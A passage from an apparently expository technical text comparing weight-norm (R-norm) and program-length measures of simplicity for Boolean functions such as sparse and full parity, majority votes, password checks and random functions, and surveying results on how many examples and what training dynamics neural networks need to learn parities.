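Gradient descent can find the many-directions network. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-layer network whose hidden weights are fixed random signs and whose outer weights start at 0. One step of gradient descent on the loss averaged over all inputs makes each outer weight proportional to its unit's correlation with parity. If all the thresholds are the same, that correlation is $\chi(w)$ times a constant. For even $d$ they set the thresholds to zero, so the step produces a random sample of the terms in the average with the smallest weight norm. They proved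 that with on the order of $d^4$ ReLU units, the output then very probably has the right sign on every input.

This success depends on the hidden weights all being the same size. When Abbe and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian distribution instead, the initial gradient differed from the gradient for random labels by an exponentially small amount. They proved that gradient descent with a little noise then does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps, even though some networks of this kind compute parity with a weight norm of order $d$.

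## Sparse parity, majority and random functions ranked both ways

On 1,024 bits, full parity has an R-norm of about 2,565. Whether that is high depends on which functions we compare it with. Some functions on the same inputs have an R-norm of 64 or less, even though they need a program a thousand bits longer than parity's. Almost all functions on these inputs have an R-norm above $2^{489}$.

### Sparse parity

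A $k$-sparse parity on $d$ bits has the same R-norm as full parity on $k$ bits. The norm can't be higher, because the smallest-norm network for the $k$ relevant bits also computes the sparse parity when every other input gets a weight of zero, and the zeros don't lengthen any weight vector. Ardeshir and colleagues cite a more general result: if a function depends on its input only through a few weighted sums, its R-norm is no higher in many dimensions than in few.

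The norm can't be lower, because any network that computes the $k$-sparse parity on all $d$ bits computes full parity on the $k$ relevant bits once the irrelevant bits are fixed at $+1$. Fixing those bits shifts each unit's threshold by a constant and removes their entries from its weight vector, which can't make the vector longer, so the network's norm doesn't increase. The lower bound of $k/8$ for $k\ge8$ therefore holds whatever $d$ is, and so does the exact norm for even $k$, which is about $2.5k$.

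A 10-sparse parity has an R-norm of 23.1, however many other bits the input has. Fixing one of the relevant bits turns a $k$-sparse parity into a $(k-1)$-sparse one, possibly with its sign reversed, so the norm never falls as $k$ rises, whether $k$ is even or odd.

The number of units behaves similarly. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, point out that a network of smooth (tanh) units needs a width of order $k$, independent of $d$, to compute a known $k$-sparse parity. Finding which bits matter is a separate, much harder problem.

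Program length does depend on $d$, and it peaks at $k=d/2$. For $d=1{,}024$, it is about 78 bits for a typical 10-sparse parity, about 1,019 for a typical 512-sparse one and 78 again for a typical 1,014-sparse one. The R-norms of these three parities rise from 23 to 1,282 to 2,540. The 10-sparse and 1,014-sparse parities therefore have equally long programs, but their norms differ by a factor of 110. The two measures rank typical parities in the same order for $k$ up to $d/2$ and in opposite orders for larger $k$.

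### Majority votes and passwords

Now take a function with a long program. Choose a string $w$ of $d$ random signs, and let the function be $+1$ if $w\cdot x\ge0$ and $-1$ otherwise. This is a majority vote in which the signs decide whether each bit counts for or against. For even $d$ the sum $w\cdot x$ is always even, so the function only has to climb from $-1$ at $w\cdot x=-2$ to $+1$ at $w\cdot x=0$, and can be flat everywhere else:

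$$[w\cdot x+2]_+-[w\cdot x]_+-1 .$$

Each of the two units has an outer weight of size 1 and an input weight vector of length $\sqrt d$. The R-norm is therefore at most $2\sqrt d$, which is 64 for 1,024 bits. The R-norm of full parity is about 40 times as large.

A program for this function has to contain $w$. Reversing the sign of $w_i$ reverses the direction in which bit $i$ moves the vote, so each of the $2^d$ sign strings gives a different function. By the usual counting argument, a typical one needs a program of about $d$ bits, here 1,024.

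If all the signs in $w$ are positive, the program is one line long, but the R-norm is the same because it depends only on the Euclidean length of $w$, which doesn't change when a sign is reversed. More generally, the R-norm stays the same under any rotation of the input space, so a ridge function can point in any direction without changing its R-norm, however many bits it takes to specify that direction.

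The bound on the norm can even fall as the program gets longer. Suppose each entry of $w$ is chosen at random from $-1$, $0$ and $+1$. Specifying $w$ now takes $\log_23$ bits per entry, or 1,623 bits in total. About a third of the entries are zero, so the weight vector is shorter, and the same two-unit construction has a norm of about 52.

A password check is another example. Let the function be $-1$ on one secret string $p$ and $+1$ on every other string. A single unit is enough:

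$$1-[\,p\cdot x-(d-2)\,]_+ .$$

At $x=p$ the sum $p\cdot x$ equals $d$ and the unit outputs 2. Everywhere else the sum is at most $d-2$ and the unit outputs 0. For $d=1{,}024$, the R-norm is at most $\sqrt d=32$, and a typical password takes 1,024 bits to write down.

### Why a small norm can hide many bits

The R-norm measures how sharply a function bends, added up over all directions. Ongie and colleagues showed that the R-norm of a bump of fixed height and radius $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$, while every sufficiently smooth function has a finite R-norm that can be bounded using the size of its derivatives. Such a bound doesn't depend on how long it takes to describe the function's shape, so a smooth curve with an arbitrary shape can have as small an R-norm as one with a simple formula.

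The precision of the weights also does not add to the norm. The function $c\,x_1$, where $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 with a million random decimal digits, needs a program of over three million bits. Its R-norm is zero because it is linear, and would be at most 2 if linear functions counted toward the norm.

With yes-or-no functions, the digits of the weights can hide less information. Extra digits in a weight matter only if they separate two inputs with different answers, and separating two inputs that lie very close together along $w$ takes a steep slope, which raises the norm. This leads to a limit on program length. Suppose a yes-or-no function on $d$ bits has R-norm $B$.

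The first step is to replace the ReLU units with threshold units. A ReLU is a sum of thresholds, since $[y]_+$ is the integral over $t>0$ of the function that is 1 when $y>t$ and 0 otherwise. On strings of bits, $w\cdot x+b$ is at most $2\sqrt d$, so threshold units with a total outer weight of $2\sqrt d$ can replace a ReLU unit with an outer weight of 1. Threshold units can also replace the free linear term, because each single bit is a threshold unit with outputs $\pm1$. At every input, the ReLU units contribute at most $2\sqrt dB$ in size, and the linear term makes up the difference between their contribution and $\pm1$. Its coefficients therefore add up to at most $2\sqrt dB+1$ in absolute value. The function is then a combination of $\pm1$ threshold units with total outer weight $V\le4\sqrt dB+1$.

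The second step is to keep only a sample of them. Draw $n$ threshold units at random, with probabilities proportional to their outer weights, and give each an equal vote. Kůrková, Savický and Hlaváčková (1998), in *Representations and rates of approximation of real-valued Boolean functions by neural networks*, give a bound that comes from this kind of sampling. Some choice of $n$ units is within

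$$V\sqrt{\frac{2(d+1)\ln2}{n}}$$

of the function at every input. Once this is below 1 the vote has the right sign everywhere, and that takes about $1.4\,dV^2$ units.

Finally, there are fewer than $2^{d^2}$ different threshold functions on $d$ bits, a classical count that Kůrková and Sanguineti also use, so a program can name each one with $d^2$ bits. Multiplying this by the number of units gives, for $B\ge1$ and up to a constant,

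$$K(f)\;\lesssim\;22\,d^4B^2 .$$

For $d=1{,}024$ and $B=64$, the limit is about $10^{17}$ bits. This bound is very loose for a majority vote, which needs 1,024 bits. But the table of answers for all 1,024-bit inputs has $2^{1024}$ entries, or about $10^{308}$, so a function with a small norm does have a short program compared with its table.

No inequality of this kind holds in the other direction, because some functions, such as inner product mod 2, have short programs but norms that grow exponentially.

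### Almost all functions have an enormous norm

A function whose answers come from $2^d$ coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than $2^d$ bits. The inequality above then gives an R-norm of at least about $2^{d/2}/(5d^2)$, which is more than $2^{489}$ when $d = 1{,}024$.

Kůrková and Sanguineti reached the same kind of conclusion for threshold units using correlations. The correlation between a fixed threshold unit and a random function is an average of $2^d$ coin tosses. By the Chernoff bound, the probability that its size reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2^d\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are fewer than $2^{d^2}$ threshold functions, so for large $d$ almost certainly none of them has a correlation above $1.2\,d\,2^{-d/2}$. A function that correlates this weakly with every unit needs outer weights that add up to at least $2^{d/2}/(1.2\,d)$. Their worked example uses a larger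 $\varepsilon$ and gives the weaker bound $2^{d/4}$, which is still exponential.

No function can have a much larger R-norm than a random function. Every yes-or-no function is a weighted sum of the $2^d$ parities, with coefficients whose squares add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most $2^{d/2}$. This sum is the function's spectral norm, which Kůrková and colleagues use to bound how many threshold units an approximation needs. Each parity has an R-norm of at most about $2.5d$, so no function on $d$ bits has an R-norm above $2.5\,d\,2^{d/2}$, or $2^{524}$ for 1,024 bits. The norm of a typical function is therefore the square root of its program length, apart from factors polynomial in $d$.

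### The two rankings at 1,024 bits

All the entries below follow from formulas, not from trained networks. Each program length is for a typical member of the family, assumes the program is given $d$, and omits the additive constant.

| Function of 1,024 bits | Program length $K$, in bits | R-norm |
|---|---|---|
| One input bit | 10 | 0 |
| 10-sparse parity | 78 | 23.1 |
| Password check | 1,024 | at most 32 |
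| Majority with random signs | 1,024 | at most 64 |
| 512-sparse parity | 1,019 | 1,282 |
| 1,014-sparse parity | 78 | 2,540 |
| Full parity | a constant | 2,565 |
| Random function | about $2^{1024}$ | between $2^{489}$ and $2^{524}$ |

If we leave full parity aside, both rankings put a single bit at the simple end and a random function at the complex end. They disagree about full parity and the 1,014-sparse parity, which have short programs but high norms, and about the password check and the random-sign majority, which have long programs but low norms. If full parity and a majority vote with 1,024 arbitrary signs both fitted the data, a learner with a norm-based prior would pick the majority vote, and a learner with a description-length prior would pick full parity.

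Full parity has such a short program because a program can repeat an instruction, and the same loop can multiply ten bits or 1,024. *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure of complexity without loops, the number of binary connectives (such as "and" and "or") in the shortest formula for a function. A formula has to include every bit that matters, so full parity on 1,024 bits needs at least 1,023 connectives, while a 10-sparse parity needs at least 9. These numbers are exact if "exclusive or" is among the connectives. Formula length therefore ranks the parities in the same order as the R-norm does, including those with $k$ above $d/2$.

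The entropy in that paper's title depends only on the fraction of inputs that get the answer "yes", and it is highest when that fraction is one half. A single input bit and full parity therefore have exactly the same entropy, and a random function has almost the same. Only the password check differs much, with an entropy of almost zero. Whether a function is "simple" in this sense has little to do with either column of the table.

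### Where the norm does track description length

For descriptions that don't involve repetition, a short description can guarantee a small norm. A decision tree looks at one input bit, then at another that may depend on the first answer, and so on until it reaches a leaf with the output. Suppose a tree has $s$ leaves and never looks at more than $h$ bits on the way to one. For each leaf, one ReLU unit of the kind in the password check can output 1 on the inputs that reach the leaf and 0 on the rest, with a norm of at most $\sqrt h/2$. Adding these up with the right signs gives

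$$\|f\|_{\mathcal R}\le\tfrac12\,s\sqrt h .$$

A tree with 32 leaves at depth 5, on 1,024 input bits, takes at most 342 bits to describe, ten for each of the 31 questions and one for each leaf. Its R-norm is at most 36. Kůrková and colleagues proved a related result, that a function computed by a tree with $s$ leaves has spectral norm at most $s$. Neither bound is useful for full parity, because a tree for it must test all $d$ input bits on every path and so has $2^d$ leaves.

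The R-norm also separates parity from random functions far better than the disagreements in the table might suggest. By the inequality $K(f)\lesssim22\,d^4B^2$, fewer than $2^{10^{21}}$ functions on 1,024 bits have an R-norm as low as full parity's. There are $2^{2^{1024}}$ functions in total, and $2^{1024}$ is about $10^{308}$. A norm-based prior therefore ranks full parity above all but a vanishing fraction of the alternatives, as a description-length prior does. The two priors differ in how they order functions within that fraction.

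This matters in practice only if most of the alternatives that fit the data look random. A preference for small norms is enough to reject a function that looks random across the whole cube, but not a majority vote with a thousand arbitrary signs.

### Do additive constants make the ranking meaningless?

Changing the universal machine can shift program lengths by hundreds of bits, which is more than the $K$ entries for a single bit, a 10-sparse parity and full parity. These three entries therefore have no definite meaning at $d=1{,}024$, since a different machine could put the functions in any order.

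The choice of machine matters less when comparing full parity with a random-sign majority. Someone could design a machine on which one particular sign string has a one-bit program, but no machine can do this for most of the $2^d$ strings, because there are too few short programs. A machine can still make the parity program long. Suppose that program is 10,000 bits long on some machine. Then a random-sign majority on 1,024 bits may well have the shorter program. But the parity program stays at 10,000 bits as $d$ grows, while the majority needs about $d$ bits, so parity has the shorter program again by $d=20{,}000$. On every machine the gap eventually grows by about one bit for each extra input. The R-norm of full parity also grows to at least $1.25\sqrt d$ times that of the majority, so the disagreement between the two rankings widens in both program length and R-norm.

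The comparison between a 10-sparse parity and full parity is weaker. The gap in program length also grows without limit, but only by ten bits each time $d$ doubles, so the input would need more than $2^{100}$ bits for the gap to reach 1,000 bits. Letting $k$ grow with $d$ makes the comparison stronger. A typical parity of $\sqrt d$ bits takes about 202 bits to specify when $d=1{,}024$, and this length grows faster than $\sqrt d$. Its R-norm is lower than full parity's by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$.

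Theorems about random networks have the same problem with constants. Mingard and colleagues discuss the bound $P(f)\lesssim2^{-(b\tilde K(f)+a)}$ on the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the function $f$. $\tilde K$ is a computable stand-in for program length, such as the size of a compressed table of answers, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. They point out that the rigorous version holds only for the true $K$, and only when $K$ is large enough. Full parity has a constant $K$, so we can learn little about it from such a theorem.

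The norm depends on the architecture, even as $d$ grows. Changing the type of hidden unit can change the order of the functions in the table. With threshold units, majority still has a smaller norm than parity. A majority vote is a single unit with an outer weight of 2, while full parity on 1,024 bits has a norm of about 80. Kůrková and Sanguineti proved that with narrow enough Gaussian units centred on the corners of the cube, every yes-or-no function has an exponentially large norm, including a majority vote.

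With units that compute parities, some pairs of functions rank in the opposite order. Full parity then has a norm of 1. Kůrková and colleagues consider a function that is $-1$ if the number of ones leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 4, and $+1$ otherwise. Its program is about as short as parity's, and its norm with threshold units is at most $d+1$. But when it is written as a sum of parities, its coefficients are all equal in size, so its norm with parity units is $2^{d/2}$, the largest possible for a yes-or-no function. For 1,024 bits, its norm is at most 1,025 with threshold units and is $2^{512}$ with parity units.

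## Learning parity from examples

The R-norms in the last two sections are for functions that match parity on all $2^d$ inputs. A learner with a norm-based prior sees only $n$ of those inputs, drawn at random, and fits them with a minimum-norm interpolant. This interpolant will be close to parity only if no very different network fits the same examples with smaller weights.

### How many examples identify a parity

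Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out any given wrong parity with probability one half. There are $2^d$ parities on $d$ bits, and after $n$ examples fewer than $2^{d-n}$ wrong ones still fit on average. On 1,024 bits, 1,034 examples leave only the right parity with probability above 99.9%. Finding it is also computationally easy. With the bits written as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in $d$ unknowns, which record whether each bit belongs to $S$. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out that Gaussian elimination solves this system.

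A learner who knows that the parity is 10-sparse needs even fewer examples. Only about $2^{78}$ parities on 1,024 bits are 10-sparse, so 88 examples are enough to identify the right one.

With a description-length prior, the learner need not know in advance that the function is a parity. Suppose the shortest program for full parity has 200 bits. Fewer than $2^{201}$ programs are that short, and a function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability $0.9^n$. After 1,400 examples, the chance that any of these programs fits the data and is still wrong on a tenth of the inputs is below one in a thousand. The number of examples does not depend on $d$. No algorithm can carry out the search for the shortest program that fits the data, but the calculation gives a standard for judging the norm-based prior.

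### Memorising is cheaper than parity

The norm-based prior does badly from the start. A linear function has $d+1$ parameters, so it can almost certainly fit up to $d$ random examples exactly, and its R-norm is zero. Every minimum-norm interpolant is then linear, so it has no correlation with any parity of two or more bits. For the 10-sparse parity, 88 examples are enough to identify the function, but the minimum-norm interpolant is still uncorrelated with it after a thousand.

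With more than $d$ examples, the network needs hidden units, and a unit like the one in the password check can memorise an example. That unit needed a steep slope because it had to tell the password from strings that differ in a single bit. Random examples lie much further apart. On 1,024 bits, take an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ and use the unit

$$y_i\,\frac{[\,x_i\cdot x-256\,]_+}{768}.$$

The unit for $x_i$ outputs $y_i$ at $x_i$, where the sum is 1,024, and 0 at any input that agrees with $x_i$ in at most 640 places. Two random strings agree in more than 640 places with probability below $e^{-32}$, so among 12,400 random examples the chance that any pair does is less than one in a million. Since $x_i$ has Euclidean length 32, each unit adds $32/768=1/24$ to the R-norm. The memorising network therefore has an R-norm of at most 517, about a fifth of full parity's 2,565.

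The minimum-norm interpolant has a norm no larger than that, which limits how well it can predict. On 1,024 bits, a unit with a weight vector of length 1 has a correlation of at most $1/2{,}565$ with full parity. A network with an R-norm of 517 therefore has a correlation of at most 0.2 with parity, and its root-mean-square error over all inputs is at least 0.8. With 2,000 examples, nearly twice as many as it takes to identify the parity, the correlation is at most 0.03 and the error is at least 0.97, hardly better than always outputting 0.

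These bounds apply to the squared error, so they do not rule out an output that is close to zero almost everywhere but has the right sign more often than chance.

### The threshold near $d^2$

Memorising $n$ examples with one unit each takes a norm of order $n/\sqrt d$, which reaches the norm of parity when $n$ is of order $d^{3/2}$. Ardeshir and colleagues found a way to memorise them with a smaller norm by letting examples share a unit. They divide the examples into groups of about $d/\ln d$, all with the same label. For each group they take the shortest vector $w$ with $w\cdot x=1$ for every example $x$ in the group, which exists because there are fewer equations than unknowns. The unit $[\,2w\cdot x-1\,]_+$ then outputs 1 on the whole group.

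Sharing helps because the length of $w$ is only about $\sqrt{m/d}$ for a group of $m$ examples, so a group four times as large needs a vector only twice as long. The groups can't grow indefinitely, however. At examples outside the group, $w\cdot x$ is random with a typical size equal to the length of $w$, and the largest values among all the examples are about $\sqrt{\ln d}$ times that. They have to stay below $1/2$ for the unit to be off, which limits $m$ to the order of $d/\ln d$. There are $n/m$ groups, so the total norm is of order

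$$\frac nm\sqrt{\frac md}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{md}}\approx\frac{n\sqrt{\ln d}}{d}.$$

The lemma as published gives a norm of at most $4n\sqrt{\ln d}/d$, with probability at least one half, for $n$ up to some constant times $d^2$. Parity needs at least $d/8$, so memorising is cheaper whenever

$$n<\frac{d^2}{32\sqrt{\ln d}} .$$

The bound on the correlation with parity is proportional to $n$, so the correlation could still be large just below this threshold but is at most 0.1 at a tenth of it. Ardeshir and colleagues conclude that if $n$ grows more slowly than $d^2/\sqrt{\ln d}$, then with probability at least one half, every minimum-norm interpolant has error tending to 1. The same holds for the parity of any fixed fraction of the bits.

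For $d=1{,}024$ the formula gives about 12,400 examples, twelve times as many as are enough to identify the parity. The order of growth is more reliable than this figure, because the lemma does not give the constant that limits $n$, and the group size chosen in its proof leads to a factor of 64 instead of 4. A factor of 64 would lower the threshold to about 780 examples, fewer than $d$. The network with one unit per example doesn't depend on either constant, so its bounds for 1,024 bits still hold.

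### An upper bound of order $d^3$

With enough examples, minimising the norm does lead to parity. Parity fits every sample, so the minimum-norm interpolant never has a norm above order $d$. For networks with R-norm at most $B$ on inputs of length $\sqrt d$, a standard argument shows that the error on new inputs exceeds the error on the examples by at most about $B\sqrt{d/n}$. Setting $B=d$ and the error to $\epsilon$ gives $n$ of order $d^3/\epsilon^2$. Ardeshir and colleagues proved that with this many examples, every minimum-norm interpolant has a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ once its outputs are cut off at $\pm1$. The sign is then wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Once $n$ is of order $d^3\ln d$, every network that fits the examples very probably has a norm of at least order $d$, so memorising them no longer gives a norm of smaller order than parity's.

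The lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of about $d\sqrt{\ln d}$. For 1,024 bits, ignoring constants, they are 400,000 and 1.1 billion examples. Ardeshir and colleagues think the gap can shrink because their memorising network uses a construction that researchers suspect is not the smoothest possible, and a smoother one would raise the lower bound. Even at the current lower bound, the norm-based learner needs far more than the roughly $d$ examples that determine a parity.

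The same reasoning applies to a $k$-sparse parity, whose norm is about $2.5k$ instead of $2.5d$. Memorising the examples stops giving a smaller norm than computing the parity at roughly $kd$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and the standard argument suggests that about $k^2d$ examples are enough. For a fixed small $k$, both numbers are of order $d$.

### Two relevant bits among many

For two relevant bits, a preference for small norms has a proven advantage over another common account of how networks learn. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, constructed inputs whose first two coordinates are $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ for one label and $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ for the other. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are random bits that have no bearing on the label. Turning the first two axes by 45 degrees makes this the parity of two bits. The network

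$$|x_1|-|x_2|=[x_1]_++[-x_1]_+-[x_2]_+-[-x_2]_+$$

computes the label with four units, and its outer weights add up to 4 in absolute value whatever $d$ is.

Wei and colleagues compared two ways of training. The first minimises the classification loss plus a very small penalty on the squared weights. They proved that the best network under this rule has the largest possible margin for its norm, which means that its output on the least confident example is as large as the norm allows. Such a network is the counterpart of a minimum-norm interpolant when only the sign of the output counts. Its error on new inputs is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough.

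The second is a kernel method, which predicts with a weighted sum of fixed similarities between a new input and the training examples. A very wide network trained without a penalty from large random initial weights behaves like a kernel method, because its hidden weights barely change. Wei and colleagues proved that with up to about $d^2$ examples, any such sum is very likely to be wrong on a constant fraction of inputs, whatever its weights. Ignoring constants, for 1,024 coordinates that is about a million examples, compared with about a thousand for the first method.

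The difference comes from the hidden units. The penalised network can point its units at the two informative coordinates, which keeps its norm small. The kernel corresponds to infinitely many random units that point in all directions, and a function built from them can't concentrate on two coordinates without very large coefficients. With limited examples, the kernel fits the labels partly through the random bits, which don't help on new inputs.

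This advantage is relative to a fixed kernel. Specifying which two of 1,024 input bits matter takes 19 bits of information, so about 30 examples are enough to identify the parity of two ordinary bits. A minimum-norm learner instead fits the first thousand examples with a linear function, which has zero correlation with the parity. When few bits are relevant, the norm-based prior does much better than the kernel but still needs many more examples than the description-length prior.

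### Small networks that training does not reach

All these results assume that the learner finds the network with the smallest norm. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent finds it in a polynomial number of steps, but only for networks of infinite width. For a network of finite width and a parity of many bits, finding this network is the harder part of the problem.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that parity can be hard to learn even when training does not get stuck in local minima, points where every small change to the weights increases the loss. They studied tree tensor networks, in which every node of a tree multiplies together the signals from the nodes below it. Such a network can compute parity with a size proportional to the number of bits. They proved that if the network can compute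 the target, then any local minimum whose norm cannot be reduced by rebalancing the weights is a global minimum.

Training is slow in these networks because the loss landscape is flat. Furman and colleagues found a saddle point of order at least $d/2$ around a half-learned solution for the parity of $d$ bits. Roughly, moving a small distance $r$ away from it lowers the loss by at most something like $r^{d/2}$. For 100 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is $10^{-50}$.

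Michael Kearns had given a more general reason in the 1990s, when he introduced statistical queries. A learner in this model can query the average of any bounded function of the input and the label, with an error of up to $\tau$, but has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent on the average loss fits this model because each entry of the gradient is such an average.

The limit follows from the fact that different parities are uncorrelated. The only part of a query that depends on the target is the correlation between the target and some function $h$ with values between $-1$ and $1$. The squares of the correlations of $h$ with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation above $\tau$ in size. For all the others, 0 is an acceptable answer. Each query therefore rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ parities, and finding a $k$-sparse parity takes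 on the order of

$$\tau^2\binom dk$$

queries. For $k=10$, $d=1{,}024$ and $\tau=0.001$, this is about $3\times10^{17}$, although 88 examples contain enough information. Gaussian elimination gets around the limit by using the exact label of each example instead of averages.

A typical $k$-sparse parity has a program of $K \approx \log_2\binom dk$ bits, so the number of queries is about $\tau^2 2^K$. This limit rises with program length and is not directly connected to weight norm. It is the same for a 10-sparse parity on 1,024 bits as for a 1,014-sparse one, although the 1,014-sparse parity has a much larger norm.

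### How gradient descent finds a few bits

For small $k$, ordinary training comes fairly close to the limit. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind reached full accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of $d$, with an exponent proportional to $k$. In most runs the error stayed near one half for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

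That pattern looks like a random search that eventually gets lucky, but a random search would sometimes succeed early. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw no early successes. They traced the progress to a small difference in the gradient. Take a single ReLU unit with all input weights equal to 1, and train it to correlate with $\chi_S$. The gradient for weight $i$ is, up to sign, the average of

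$$\chi_S(x)\,x_i\quad\text{over inputs with } \textstyle\sum_j x_j\ge0,$$

counting the other inputs as zero. If bit $i$ is in $S$, then $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$ is a parity of $k-1$ bits, because $x_i^2=1$. If not, it is a parity of $k+1$ bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so for even $k$ the relevant weights have larger gradients from the first step.

The difference is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. An average over $n$ examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so detecting the difference takes on the order of $d^{k-1}$ examples. For a 4-sparse parity on 1,024 bits, this is about a billion examples, although about 45 are enough to identify the parity. The relevant weights grow steadily, but their growth doesn't show in the error until late in training.

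*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an algorithm that reaches the limit up to logarithmic factors. Its hidden units raise their weighted sum to the power $k$, and the number of units grows exponentially in $k$ but does not grow with $d$. Each step changes a weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient's sign, but ignores gradients below a threshold. Weight decay then shrinks every weight a little. The relevant weights keep receiving updates, while the gradients of the irrelevant ones fall below the threshold, so those weights decay towards zero. About $d^{k-1}$ examples and on the order of $\log d$ steps are enough.

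Weight decay thus helps this algorithm find the sparse parity, but it works together with a gradient that already points to the right bits. Getting that gradient takes far more examples than identifying the parity does. Kou and colleagues compare their result with an earlier method that needs only about $d$ examples, in line with the estimate for minimum-norm networks, but requires exponentially many units and steps in $d$.

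### Width as a substitute for precision

About $k$ units can represent a $k$-sparse parity once the relevant bits are known. The main result of Singh and colleagues is how much more width a network needs to find those bits. Width here means effective width, the number of independent directions needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden units, so a thousand copies of one unit have an effective width of 1.

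In their model, the learner receives each gradient entry with an error of up to $\tau$ and can't change the hidden weights as long as all the reported entries are zero. If the hidden units are too much alike, some parities produce no gradient larger than $\tau$, and learning never starts. Ignoring the signs of the weights, which don't affect the size of any gradient for parity, the effective width required at the start is of order

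$$d^{\,k-1}\tau^2,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Without this symmetry argument, their general theorem gives the weaker lower bound $d^{k-2}\tau^2$.

Singh and colleagues proved that this width is also sufficient by assigning each hidden unit a pool of $s$ inputs. A relevant bit produces a signal of order $s^{-(k-1)/2}$ in the gradient of a unit whose pool contains the other $k-1$ relevant bits, so smaller pools tolerate more noise. But it takes about $(d/s)^{k-1}\log d$ pools to make sure some pool contains the right bits. A network with pools of nearly all $d$ inputs needs only a few units but a very precise gradient. Shrinking the pools to about $k$ inputs allows a rough gradient but raises the number of units needed to the order of $d^{k-1}$.

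An average over $n$ examples has $\tau^2$ of about $1/n$, so the formula becomes a trade-off between effective width and the number of examples, whose product must be about $d^{k-1}$. For a 4-sparse parity on 1,024 bits, the product is about a billion. The conversion is exact only while the hidden weights stay fixed, and Singh and colleagues treat it as an approximation for real training. They tested it on 3-sparse parities of 5 to 11 bits. The effective width summed over all training steps grew roughly as $d^2$, as predicted, but the range of $d$ was very small.

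More width does not always help, because once the effective width exceeds the number of examples, the output layer may be able to fit them all before the hidden layer has learned the relevant bits. In experiments with three relevant bits out of ten, adding width beyond a certain point still made the network fit the training examples faster, but no longer made it improve faster on new ones. The runs with stronger weight decay followed the predicted trade-off most closely.

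### One fixed function and the starting weights

The statistical-query limit doesn't explain why full parity is hard to learn. It implies that for any algorithm, some parity in a large family is hard to learn. But there is only one full parity, and an algorithm could output it without making any queries. A proof that one function is hard to learn has to assume a particular kind of network and training.

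Shoshani and Shamir gave such a proof for two-layer ReLU networks. The sawtooth can compute a parity of any $k$ bits with only about $k$ units. But if training starts from Gaussian weights and adds a little Gaussian noise at each step, the network's correlation with the parity very probably stays below $e^{-k/18}$ unless the number of steps, the width or another setting is exponentially large in $k$. Their theorem applies to a loss that falls as the network's correlation with the labels rises.

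The gradient for a unit's input weights depends on how strongly parity correlates with the unit's threshold function, which is 1 where the unit is on and 0 where it is off. For parity of $k$ bits, Gaussian weights and a threshold at zero, Shoshani and Shamir proved that the square of this correlation is below $6e^{-k/4}$ on average. For 100 bits, the typical correlation is therefore less than one in 100,000.

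This bound comes from writing the squared correlation as an average over pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$ of $\chi_S(x)\,\chi_S(x')$ times the probability that the unit is on for both. The distribution of Gaussian weights is the same in every direction, so this probability depends only on $x\cdot x'$, and one can expand it in powers of $x\cdot x'$. Each term in a power below the $k$th involves fewer than $k$ bits of $x$, so its average against a parity of $k$ bits is zero. The remaining powers contribute an exponentially small amount.

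Weights of equal size are an exception. The correlation between full parity and a majority vote can be as large as order $1/\sqrt d$, so a single gradient step from random signs can learn full parity. Abbe and colleagues showed that this exception extends to almost-full parities, which leave out a fixed number $a$ of the bits. If $a$ is 1 or 2, a network with suitable thresholds and on the order of $d^{6}$ ReLU units can learn them in one step. Capping each unit's output at 5 reduces the number of units needed for full parity from $d^4$ to $d^2$.

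Learning has been proved only for starting weights that are very nearly equal in size. Abbe and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the random signs and showed that the network still learns full parity if the standard deviation of the noise is at most of order $1/d$. If the standard deviation is a large enough constant, the useful part of the hidden layer's gradient becomes exponentially small. Whether the network learns parity at noise levels between these two is an open question.

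Earlier results show that gradient descent with large batches and limited precision cannot learn the parity of $k$ out of $d$ inputs when both $k$ and $d-k$ grow with $d$, if the initialization treats the inputs alike. With random-sign initialization, the parities known to be learnable are therefore those with small $k$ or small $d-k$, which are also the ones with short programs. With Gaussian initialization, the proven lower bound on difficulty increases with $k$ up to full parity, as the weight norm does.

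## Inner product mod 2: a short program with an exponential norm

The R-norm of full parity grows only linearly with the number of bits, while its program stays the same length. A small change to the function makes the growth exponential. The new function, inner product mod 2, splits the input into $n$ pairs of bits, takes the AND of each pair, and returns the parity of the $n$ results. Its program is still one line: `return sum(a*b for a, b in zip(x, y)) % 2`.

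With $-1$ standing for a one, as before, the formula is

$$\mathrm{IP}(x,y)=\prod_{i=1}^n\tfrac12\,(1+x_i+y_i-x_iy_i),$$

because each factor is $-1$ if both bits of the pair are ones and $+1$ otherwise. The input has $d=2n$ bits.

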